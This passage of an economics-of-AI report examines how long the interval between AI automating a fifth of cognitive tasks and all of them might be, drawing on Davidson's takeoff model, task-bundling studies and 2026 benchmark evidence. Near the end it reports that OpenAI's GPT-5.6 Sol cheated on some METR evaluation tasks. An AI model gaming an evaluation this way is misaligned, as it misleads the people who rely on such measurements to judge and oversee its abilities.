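In their model, a worker can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, it can pass its work from one step to the next, and the worker checks only the final result. The intermediate steps are automated in Davidson's sense, because nobody has to look at them.

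Suppose an analyst prepares a weekly sales report in three steps, with these invented times.

| Step | By hand | Instructing AI and checking its work |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the figures | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Analysing them | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Writing the report | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |

When AI fails, the analyst has to try again. If it succeeds 90% of the time, writing the report takes 15 ÷ 0.9, or about 17 minutes on average. If the steps are handled separately, the analysis is better done by hand and the other two steps by AI. If AI does all three steps in a chain, the analyst spends 15 minutes instructing it and checking the finished report, but has to start again if any step fails. The next table compares the average time for the whole report.

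| AI's success rate at each step | Analysis by hand, AI for the rest | AI chain for all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 70% | 51 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 43 minutes | 21 minutes |

When the success rate rises from 60% to 70%, it becomes worthwhile to give AI the analysis as well, even though the analyst still does that step faster by hand. A fairly small improvement in AI can therefore lead a firm to automate a whole block of work. But if steps that only people can do well separate the steps that suit AI, the AI steps don't form long chains, and AI may save little time even when it is good at most of the job.

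Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of this in real work. They combined Eloundou's exposure ratings with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude models for, and had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order. The tasks people gave to AI tended to be next to each other in that order. Among occupations with similar exposure, people used AI less where the tasks suited to it were scattered. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, they were more likely to be automated where AI also did the neighbouring tasks.

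This evidence fits the model but does not establish the cause. Neighbouring tasks are often alike, so AI might be good at both for the same reason. Comparing similar tasks across occupations reduces this problem, though the results still depend on a language model's estimate of the order in which people do the tasks.

### The cost of the last few per cent

Firms might also automate only part of a single task and never automate the rest. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that this is often the cheapest permanent arrangement, because the last gains in accuracy cost the most. They studied computer vision, the use of AI to recognise things in images.

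In their model, a firm chooses how accurate its AI should be in order to minimise

total cost = pay for the work left to people + cost of building and running the AI

A more accurate AI leaves people with less to do but costs more. The saving grows fairly steadily as the AI removes more of the uncertainty in a task, but the cost rises more and more steeply. If further accuracy starts to cost more than it saves while the AI is still worse than the staff, the firm stops improving it and people finish the work.

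Li and colleagues measure how much time AI saves by counting the decisions left to the person. Suppose a radiologist must choose between 64 equally likely diagnoses. Each yes-or-no decision can halve the list, so finding the right diagnosis takes six decisions. If AI narrows the list to four, two decisions remain, and the radiologist saves two thirds of the time. Psychologists have found since the 1950s that the time people take to choose rises in proportion to the number of these decisions.

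To estimate the cost curve, the researchers adapted an existing image-recognition model to new tasks in 80 set-ups, varying the number of categories, the number of training images and the size of the model. The table shows the share of human time that AI could save with two training budgets. The larger budget has four times as much data. It also has about 100 times as much computation, because the model is 20 times as big and trains for five times as many steps.

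| Images to sort into | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

Using 100 times the computation saves only another 11% of the original time on the simple task. It helps much more with the complex task, but a quarter of the work remains.

The researchers then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations. They asked 3,778 people familiar with these occupations how often workers make mistakes. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many visual decisions each task involves and how much of the task depends on sight, and five researchers checked the estimates. The results depend almost entirely on how many firms can share one AI system.

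| Who uses each AI system | Pay saved by full automation | Pay saved by partial automation | Pay for visual work that people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

If every firm has to develop its own system, automation saves about 11% of the pay for visual work, and more than three quarters of the saving comes from partial automation. Over 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because most are too small to recover development costs. If the whole economy shares one system for each task, nearly all of the work is worth automating fully.

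This undercuts the claim that partial automation is permanent. Li and colleagues treat sharing across the economy as an upper limit and sharing within an industry as more realistic in the near term. But even when a system is shared only within a narrowly defined industry, automation saves 96.7% of the pay. In those industries, systems that automate a task only partly still do 93.4% of its visual work on average. The steep cost curve matters much less when thousands of users share the cost.

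Some tasks remain expensive to automate fully even when AI is shared within an industry. Airport security screeners mostly sort images into fewer than ten categories, and shared AI could save 24% of their working time, almost all of it through full automation. Zoologists may have to tell 250 or more kinds of animal apart. They spend 13% of their working time on visual tasks, and AI could save about 6% of their working time, entirely through partial automation.

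These figures may not apply to other kinds of AI. Visual work accounts for less than 4% of all US pay, so it could make up only a small part of the first fifth of cognitive tasks to be automated. In the model, each visual task consists of choosing from a fixed list of categories, but no such list exists for drafting a strategy or calming an angry client. The model also assumes that firms must train a separate system for each task, whereas one language model can do many. Companies already rent language models to millions of users, as Li and colleagues point out, so the second row of the table is a better guide to these systems than the first. Firms would still have to supply each language model with knowledge of their own business.

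The most important assumption for the bundling objection is that people can continue exactly where the AI stopped. A radiologist who doesn't trust the AI's list of four diagnoses has to consider all 64 again, so the AI saves no work. The model leaves out the work of checking the AI's output and passing tasks between people and AI, so it can't be used to determine whether this extra work would prevent partial automation.

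### Conditions for a separate first fifth

Studies of radiologists suggest that it helps to hand whole cases to AI. Li and colleagues cite a large experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate. A later paper by Agarwal and co-authors found that the best approach was to let AI decide the cases it was confident about and give the uncertain ones to people. With this division, showing people the AI's predictions added little benefit, partly because they made less effort when the AI seemed sure.

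Automating some cases completely could save much more work than partly automating every case. An office that handles 1,000 insurance claims a week, at 12 minutes each, would spend 200 hours on them. If AI drafted every decision and staff spent eight minutes checking each one, they would still work 133 hours. If AI settled 700 claims alone and staff did the other 300 by hand, they would work 60 hours, or about 69 if they also checked a tenth of the AI's decisions. Even with those checks, the second arrangement would save about 65% of the work, compared with 33% for the first. However, it requires an AI that can tell which claims it is likely to get wrong, and mistakes that cost little enough that nobody has to check every decision.

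AI could take over an entire job if the job has only a few core tasks. For this reason, Imas is more worried about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score much higher on exposure. Other people often load the truck and organise the route, so reliable self-driving would remove most of the driver's job. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living. A consultant's job combines research, analysis, presentations and client relationships, so a firm would still need the consultant even if AI could analyse the data.

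Firms also need time to redesign jobs. Gans writes that if AI reads a hospital's scans, the hospital has to decide whether the former radiologist should both advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or whether two specialists should divide that work. Davidson accepted that firms would have far more opportunity to make such changes if several decades separated 20%-AI from 100%-AI, but he expected the interval to be less than twenty years even if the difficulty gap was large.

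The interval between automating the first fifth of cognitive tasks and automating the rest depends partly on how much time firms have to reorganise. If AI improves slowly, they have time to separate the tasks it can do, so the first fifth is automated early and the wait for the rest is longer. AI might weaken this effect by doing some of the reorganising itself, for example by converting old records or writing software that connects one system to another.

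On this evidence, automating a fifth of cognitive tasks well before the rest seems feasible, but that fifth would probably come from particular kinds of work. Claims processing, routine customer questions, translation and driving involve many similar cases or a few core tasks, and firms can often hand all of the work to AI. Work with tasks as intertwined as those in Davidson's own research may stay with people until AI can do almost all of it, even if AI becomes very good at the individual tasks.

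## How long the interval from a fifth to everything might last

Davidson estimated the length of the interval as one would estimate the length of a journey, by dividing a distance by a speed:

years = difficulty gap ÷ yearly growth in effective compute

His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude. He expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, if AI did not speed up its own development. At that rate, crossing the gap would take about eight years. The table applies the same calculation to other gaps and growth rates.

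| Difficulty gap | At 0.5 orders a year | At 1 order a year | At 2 orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order (10 times) | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 4 orders (10,000 times) | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 8 orders (100 million times) | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |

The effective compute of a training run is the product of algorithm quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude, add up. Davidson expected algorithms to become twice as good about every 2.2 years. He expected worldwide spending on AI chips to double every three years, and computation per dollar to double at the same rate at first and then faster. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so together these give roughly a third of an order of magnitude a year, rising slowly. For a few years, developers can increase effective compute faster by using a larger share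 of the world's AI chips for a single training run. Davidson put total growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 once that share stops growing.

When he wrote, effective compute had been growing about twice as fast as the average he used. He used a lower average because of the limit on chips and because he chose a cautious figure for algorithms. On a standard image-recognition test, the computation needed to reach a given score had halved every 16 months. He assumed that algorithms for fully capable AI improve about half as fast, because researchers can't get feedback on a system that nobody has built, whereas an image test gives them feedback quickly.

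### Evidence for the difficulty gap

The gap is much less certain than the speed. The *Takeoff speeds report* draws on several kinds of evidence and gives each a weight from one to five.

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between fields, including language benchmarks | about 5 (3 to 8) | 4 |
| Progress within one field, such as from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 4 to 5 | 3 |
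| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size among animals | about 3 | 2 |
| Length of tasks | more than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Overall | about 4 (1 to 8) | |

These judgements date from 2022 and 2023, and Davidson called them very tentative. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole exercise with 2026 models, but some of the evidence has clearly held up better than the rest.

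The benchmark estimate began with Lukas Finnveden's projections of how GPT models would score on a set of language tests as they grew. If scores rose in a straight line, the first test would pass 90% about four orders of magnitude before the last. If they followed an S-shaped curve, the gap would be about five. Davidson lowered this to three, partly because developers had found more efficient ways to spend computation on training. He then added two orders because paid work is far more varied than language tests, whose writers avoid questions that are trivial or hopeless for current models.

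Models have since mastered nearly all tests of that kind, partly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The projections did not cover these methods, so the models' success neither confirms nor refutes the original spread of four or five orders of magnitude. The two orders of magnitude that Davidson added in 2023 for the variety of paid work are still a guess.

GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson, who had used both, guessed that two more improvements of that size would take an AI from automating a fifth of language-based tasks to automating all of them. That is five orders of magnitude, or about four with more efficient training. He also looked at the board game Go, where the best player is about 2,800 Elo points above an intermediate amateur. Doubling the training computation of DeepMind's Go program added 300 to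 700 points, so four to nine doublings, or only one to three orders of magnitude, would cover that range. But covering the human range in one game is much easier than covering it in every occupation.

The comparison of GPT models is now the weakest evidence. Both models were far below the level at which AI could do a fifth of cognitive work, so we can learn little from the difference between them about the interval between that level and full automation.

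The estimates from biology convert brain size into computation. The figures for brain size and IQ imply that a brain ten times as large would be enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times the computation, which makes the gap two orders of magnitude. But people with larger brains do not get more experience to learn from. If larger AI models also needed no extra data, the gap would be one order of magnitude. Starting from an IQ of 70 and ending at 125 would halve the gap again.

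Comparisons with animals give a wider range. The difference between chimpanzees and people suggests one to two orders of magnitude. Rats have about a hundredth as many synapses as people, and Davidson thought it "not crazy" that they could do a fifth of cognitive tasks if evolution had shaped them for it. That would imply four to six orders of magnitude. Since 2023, language models have made the analogy less convincing, because their mix of strengths and weaknesses is unlike that of any animal or person.

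Suppose a fifth of tasks requires an AI to learn from stretches of thought lasting ten seconds, while the rest requires stretches of a month. A month is about 260,000 times as long, so if the compute needed rises in proportion, the remaining tasks require over five orders of magnitude more. AI agents now often finish programming work that takes a skilled person a day. This progress is compatible with long tasks requiring much more compute to learn, as well as with length hardly mattering, because a working day is only about 3,000 times as long as ten seconds. At the tenfold yearly growth that Davidson had observed, effective compute rises that much in three and a half years.

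The amount of computation needed for full automation also limits the gap. Davidson thought AI would need at least 10^27 operations, measured with 2020 algorithms, to do a fifth of cognitive tasks. If it needs 10^36 to do all of them, the gap cannot exceed nine orders of magnitude. His best guess for the gap was two or three orders if full automation needs only 10^30 operations, and five or six if it needs 10^38 or more. After GPT-4 he came to think that 10^36 was too high, so his method now implies a gap somewhat smaller than four orders. The gap would be wider if AI could do a fifth of the work with less effective compute than he expected.

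### Where the tasks lie within the gap

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, requires an estimate of how many tasks AI can do at every level of effective compute, not just at the two milestones. It divides the gap between them into seven equal steps. AI can do half of all tasks with four steps less compute than the hardest task requires, a fifth with seven steps less, and a twentieth with nine and a half steps less. If the hardest task needs 10^36 operations and the first fifth needs 10^32, each step is 0.57 orders of magnitude, and half of all tasks need about 10^33.7 operations.

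On this curve, AI takes over 30% of tasks during the first 1.7 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute and the other 50% during the last 2.3. Automation does not slow down for the last few per cent, so the standard settings do not produce a future in which most cognitive work is automated soon but the last tenth takes decades.

The fixed steps also mean that a forecaster who raises only the requirement for the hardest tasks ends up lowering it for the easiest ones, which is hard to defend. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much effective compute as Davidson thought, perhaps because they require the compute-intensive kind of training used for AlphaStar. The forecaster has learned nothing new about easier tasks and still thinks the first fifth needs 10^32. The gap between the first fifth and everything grows from four orders of magnitude to seven,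 so each step becomes longer. Because the steps continue below a fifth, the model then assigns less compute to the easiest tasks.

An alternative curve avoids this by basing every point below 20% on the 20% milestone alone. The table gives the effective compute each version requires, as a power of ten.

| Share of tasks | Davidson's best guess | Hardest tasks 1,000 times harder | The same, with the alternative curve |
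|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

In the original model, changing only the assumption about the hardest tasks cuts the requirement for the first 5% of tasks to about a twelfth of what it was. The simulation assumes that investment in AI speeds up sharply once AI can do 6% of tasks, so the speedup starts about two and a half years earlier. With the alternative curve, the speedup starts when it did before, and the interval between automating a fifth of tasks and automating all of them lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

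The original curve is somewhat plausible, since tasks that are far apart above a fifth may well be far apart below it too. But if the first fifth is mostly office work with text and the last tasks involve directing hands on a building site, there is little reason to expect the same spacing. Nobody has measured either curve. The criticism shows that a conclusion such as "harder final tasks bring earlier investment" may come from how Davidson wrote the model rather than from anything about AI.

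*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reruns Davidson's model with a "long tail", a share of tasks that need several more orders of magnitude of computation than the rest. The standard settings have no such tail. The table shows how many years pass from when world output starts growing by at least 10% a year until AI can do everything. Without a tail, this takes five years.

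| Share of tasks in the tail | 3 extra orders | 6 extra orders | 9 extra orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| 30% | 8 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years | 41 years |

A tail of nine orders of magnitude adds ten years if it contains a tenth of the tasks and 36 years if it contains half. The smaller tail adds less time because AI that can already do 90% of tasks greatly speeds up the research needed to automate the remaining 10%. So even very hard final tasks cause a long wait only if there are many of them, or if AI helps research less than the model assumes.

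The same essay considers tasks that AI never takes over, for instance because the law reserves them for people or customers insist on a human. In its model, annual growth in world output still peaks at 44% if AI can take over at most 80% of tasks, and at 6% if the ceiling is 20%. Such barriers mostly limit the use of AI, so they could keep people in work indefinitely without lengthening the interval in Davidson's sense.

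### How AI shortens its own path

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that Davidson's simulation links three calculations. One covers the production of goods and services, another research on chips, and the third research on algorithms. The results at each point in time determine how much capital, computation and automation are available at the next, so AI that can do some of the work speeds up the arrival of AI that can do more.

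A simplified version shows the size of the effect. If AI automates a share x of tasks, total output rises by a factor between

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

For a fifth of tasks, this gives the factors of 1.25 and 1.95 mentioned earlier. The factor of 1.95 assumes unlimited AI labour. The exponent of three reflects Davidson's guess about how well doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another.

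| Share automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Davidson applied the same formula to research, replacing output with the amount of research done in a year. He thought that by the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, it might already be able to do 40% of those in AI research. Under the formula, that would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6.

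In his simulations, help from AI shortened the interval by a factor of about 2.5. This is much smaller than the gains of up to 1,000 times because those gains come late. Suppose research runs at normal speed at the start of the gap, at twice that speed when half the distance is left, and at ten times when a tenth is left. Crossing the whole gap then takes half as long as it would without help. If the speed rises with the cube of these factors, it still takes a quarter as long. Most of the time is spent on the early part of the gap, when AI is doing little of the research.

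A more detailed model of investment and its bottlenecks raised the estimate from the simple sum's eight years to about 12, and including help from AI then cut it to about five. Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs, which lowered the median to about three years. This was partly because he discarded combinations of inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. Those combinations tended to have wide gaps, so the median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The estimate also fell because, in many runs, AI research was easier to automate than other work.

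| Version | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| All cognitive tasks, if full automation needs about 10^31 operations | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Tasks in AI and chip research only | 1.6 years | 4.3 years | 14.6 years |

Going from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve and a half years in another tenth. An earlier set of runs had a median of 3.6 years. All of these figures exclude runs in which full automation did not arrive by 2100, which Davidson left out.

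Daniel Kokotajlo preferred settings that made automation arrive sooner. He put the requirement for full automation at 3 × 10^29 operations and the gap at two orders of magnitude, and assumed that research improves algorithms twice as effectively. With these inputs, the simulation has AI doing 4% of AI research tasks in 2024, 32% in 2026 and all of them by mid-2028, so going from a third to all takes only about two years.

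The simulation leaves out factors that could lengthen or shorten the interval. It does not model training data separately, so it cannot represent a shortage of recordings of the work that head nurses or mechanics do. It also assumes that AI improves smoothly as research continues. Davidson put the probability of a sudden jump near human ability, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, at about 6%. In his personal forecast, he made most of the simulation's intervals about 30% longer to allow for practical delays, but also raised the probability of an interval shorter than a year.

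### Whether progress feeds on itself

The feedback is strongest in software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that developers can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. An "intelligence explosion" here means that AI speeds up AI progress so much that advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less.

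The usual model of this, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) takes as its starting point, has the form

growth of software quality = constant × (research labour)^λ ÷ (software quality)^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers contribute, given that some of them duplicate each other's work, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research labour. The growth rate then depends on software quality to the power λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

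Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative software research doubles the quality of algorithms 1.25 times. Leaving aside duplicated work, any figure above one implies acceleration. But he got 1.25 by halving the progress on image recognition, and he considered anything from 0.8 to 5 possible, a range that includes values at which progress fades. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds that improvements come in separate steps at random times, so even someone who knew both exponents exactly could give only a range of dates.

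Research also needs computing power for experiments. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips as before would soon have far more ideas than it could test. The Full Takeoff Model includes this limit, but Davidson had little evidence of how tight the limit is. He has since written several papers on the feedback from automating AI research, including *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), with Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek.

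### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti expect the feedback to be much slower, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. Workers receive about two thirds of US output. If AI did half of their work, a third of the whole economy, with infinite productivity, they calculate that output would rise by only about 18%. Doing the same for software, which is about 2% of output, would add less than 1%.

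These figures assume that the remaining tasks continue as before. If displaced workers moved into those tasks, the gain would be larger. But most of the difference from Davidson's view comes from how easily one task can substitute for another. With Jones and Tonetti's figure for this, the exponent in Davidson's upper limit falls from 3 to about 1.4. Automating 90% of tasks then multiplies output by at most 27 instead of 1,000, and automating a fifth multiplies it by at most 1.38 instead of 1.95.

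Their two projections use the rates of automation that they measured for the past. In one, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Shortly before 2060, income becomes infinite and the model breaks down, unless some essential tasks always need people.

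Even the faster projection takes more than thirty years, compared with Davidson's median of three, but it is about economic growth, while Davidson's is about AI's abilities. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas come from spending a share of total output on research, so research speeds up only as fast as the economy does. Davidson's forecast is fast mostly because AI takes over most of AI research while the rest of the world still works as before, which Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't include.

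Weak links could exist within a laboratory too. If AI writes code a hundred times faster but people still choose which experiments to run, the speed of their choices limits the research. Davidson's simulation partly accounts for such bottlenecks. Among the inputs he tested, their strength had the sixth-largest effect on the length of the interval, behind the computation needed for full automation, the gap itself and how much effort parallel research wastes, among others. The ranking reflects only the range of strengths he tried.

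### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

AI laboratories have begun to publish evidence on whether AI is speeding up their research. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI was automating some components with people still involved. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

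This is roughly what the simplified formula predicts. If AI had fully taken over 12% of the research, the work would go 1.14 to 1.47 times as fast. Writing code is only one part of research, so the true share was probably smaller. A gain of a few per cent would be hard to distinguish from the effects of buying more chips and hiring more people.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next versions of Gemini. Even so, AI could contribute a great deal while the overall pace of progress stays the same, because ideas become harder to find and progress slows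 unless research effort keeps rising. An executive describing a product also has more reason to stress AI's contribution than someone writing a safety assessment.

A different kind of evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that this loss is key to understanding progress in AI and published OpenAI's figures, which Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

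If growth in effective compute had sped up by the same factor, from one order of magnitude a year to seven, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about seven months. But this estimate assumes that the loss falls by the same amount for every order of magnitude, and it extends a trend that is less than a year old and comes from one company.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the accumulated research around March 2026 in a model nicknamed Spud and quickly made use of computing power it could not exploit before. On this reading, the sudden fall is delayed progress by human researchers and will not continue at the same rate. The delay would account for only part of the fall, since two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by 0.044,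 while nine months at the new rate lowers it by about 0.12. However, the old rate includes the years in which OpenAI was stuck, so it probably understates normal progress.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic and noted that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of AI capabilities, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long output, such as many steps of reasoning, to reach an answer.

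Davidson's milestones depend on which tasks AI can do, so the capability indices are more direct evidence about the interval than the loss is. Judging by those indices, progress towards 100%-AI was still fast in late 2026 but had not clearly accelerated.

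## How much AI can do, and does, in 2026

Davidson estimated that the AI of the early 2020s could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Researchers have since tested much better models on paid work, and the best scores range from about 16% to more than 80%. None of these scores measures how much of all cognitive work, by value, AI can do. They differ mostly because the tests used different kinds of work and different standards for success.

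### Single tasks in writing

The broadest test comes from MIT's FutureTech research group. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from the O*NET database of US occupations. They first had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, then collected one or two written examples of each task and had five models respond to each example. People with experience of the work scored the responses from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would judge them. A 7 means the manager could use the response without changes, although it only just meets the requirements. An 8 is as good as an average worker's response, and a 9 is better.

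In more than 60,000 gradings, 60% of responses scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These figures include small and old models. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate, counting a score of at least 7 as a pass, rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Averages differed surprisingly little between fields, ranging from 50% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The test covered only the parts of a repairer's job that involve text, such as explaining a fault to a customer, so the result doesn't mean that AI is better at fixing boilers than at legal work.

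GPT-4's initial selection also removed much of the unevenness before the test began. GPT-4 passed most tasks in some groups of occupations and few in others, and the graders never saw the tasks that a language model could hardly help with. The small differences that remain are among tasks that suit language models at least a little.

In a first version from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues had results for just over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 gradings. They projected that the best models would succeed at 80% to 95% of such tasks by 2029. In the July version, which has more than three times as many gradings, they project 88% to 97% by 2030. The general pattern stayed the same.

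The test's format probably makes AI look more capable than it is. Each example contained all the information the model needed, and the model could reply in up to 700 words. It did not have to open files, find out which of two spreadsheets was current or ask a colleague what the client had meant. The word limit may have hurt AI's performance on long tasks, but the format also removed much of what makes such tasks difficult.

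### Longer tasks

Mertens and colleagues used the results to work out how success depends on the time a task takes a person. For all 41 models together, they found

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, so they are 0 when AI succeeds half the time and about 0.4 when it succeeds 60% of the time. On this curve, AI succeeds at 63% of one-hour tasks and 57% of ten-hour tasks.

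The decline is much steeper in METR's data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes with a 50% success rate. The original tests used 170 tasks from research and software engineering. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27 in their own data and −1.08 when they analysed METR's in the same way. The table shows how much this difference matters for two imaginary models that both succeed at 63% of one-hour tasks.

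| Time the task takes a person | Success with MIT's slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

With the steep slope, AI fails at most very long tasks until it improves enough, and then it soon succeeds at most of them. Mertens and colleagues compare this to a crashing wave. They call their own result a rising tide, because newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. This differs from Moravec's flooded landscape, where each place is either dry or under water, because AI's chance of success rises on almost all tasks before AI becomes dependable on any of them.

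The kind of work probably explains most of the difference. METR's tasks tend to have a definite answer, such as finding a particular bug, while many tasks in the MIT study can be done well in several ways. Mertens and colleagues checked three other explanations. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed the slope. Workers' estimates of how long tasks take would have to be wrong by a factor of about 5.5 to account for the gap. The curves for individual models and fields were also much flatter than METR's, so combining them did not hide a steep decline.

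In the MIT study, AI's success fell clearly with task length in half of the 22 fields. The decline was steepest in personal care, followed by engineering, and was about as steep in management as in computing. There was no clear relationship in law, health care or repair. Davidson listed task length first among the things that make some work easier for AI. These results support that idea only weakly, because even in personal care, making a task ten times as long lowers success by only about ten percentage points.

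The two groups also measure the speed of progress differently, so comparing their figures can mislead. In the MIT study, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, puts recent growth on METR's tasks at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from threefold a year before 2024. Measured by doubling time, AI is improving faster at general office work than at programming.

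Measured by success rates, by contrast, progress was slower in the MIT study. The log-odds of success on a given task rose by only about 0.4 a year, whereas with METR's slope, a tenfold yearly increase in task length raises them by about 1.1 a year. The MIT study's doubling time is short because AI does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, so a small improvement is enough for it to match its old success rate on much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

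METR's measure has also become less informative about the best models. METR (2026) noted in January that even its enlarged task set included relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June, METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

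### What a rising tide implies for the interval

A 60% success rate could mean that AI does six tasks out of ten perfectly and always fails at the other four. Firms could then automate the six, which would be well over a fifth of the work if each task were worth the same. The same rate could also mean that AI does each of the ten tasks acceptably six times out of ten, in which case a firm might not be able to hand over any of them without having someone check every result.

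The MIT results look more like the second case, since average success is similar across fields and task lengths. But similar averages don't rule out large differences between tasks within a field, because two legal tasks with success rates of 5% and 95% also average 50%. If AI improves fairly evenly, it will do many tasks only partly for years, then become good enough at them at about the same time.

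The study's figures give a rough idea of how close together that would be. In mid-2024, the best models succeeded at about 67% of six-minute tasks, 57% of tasks of typical length and 44% of tasks that take around five days. The next table extends these figures, assuming that the log-odds of success keep rising by 0.4 a year.

| Success rate needed | Six-minute tasks | Typical tasks | Five-day tasks |
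|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 95% | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 99% | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 |

In every row, AI reaches the longest tasks a little over two years after the shortest. The same calculation puts law only about two years behind repair. If all of this work required the same reliability, the gap between AI achieving it on the easiest tasks and on the hardest would be shorter than Davidson's median interval of three years.

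The interval would not be much longer if AI advanced as a crashing wave. Five days is roughly a thousand times as long as six minutes, and METR's time horizon would cover that range in three years at tenfold growth a year, or in more than six years at the pace before 2024. Whether AI advances as a wave or a tide affects how suddenly people in a particular job notice it more than it affects how long the whole process takes.

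Tasks also differ in how reliably they must be done, however, and this could spread automation out far more than length does. A shop may accept product descriptions that are usable 80% of the time, because an employee can quickly spot the bad ones, but a pharmacy can't accept dosage instructions that are right only 80% of the time. In the table, moving from 80% to 99% reliability takes about eight years for tasks of any length. So even if AI were equally good at every kind of task, tasks that tolerate errors would be automated long before tasks that don't.

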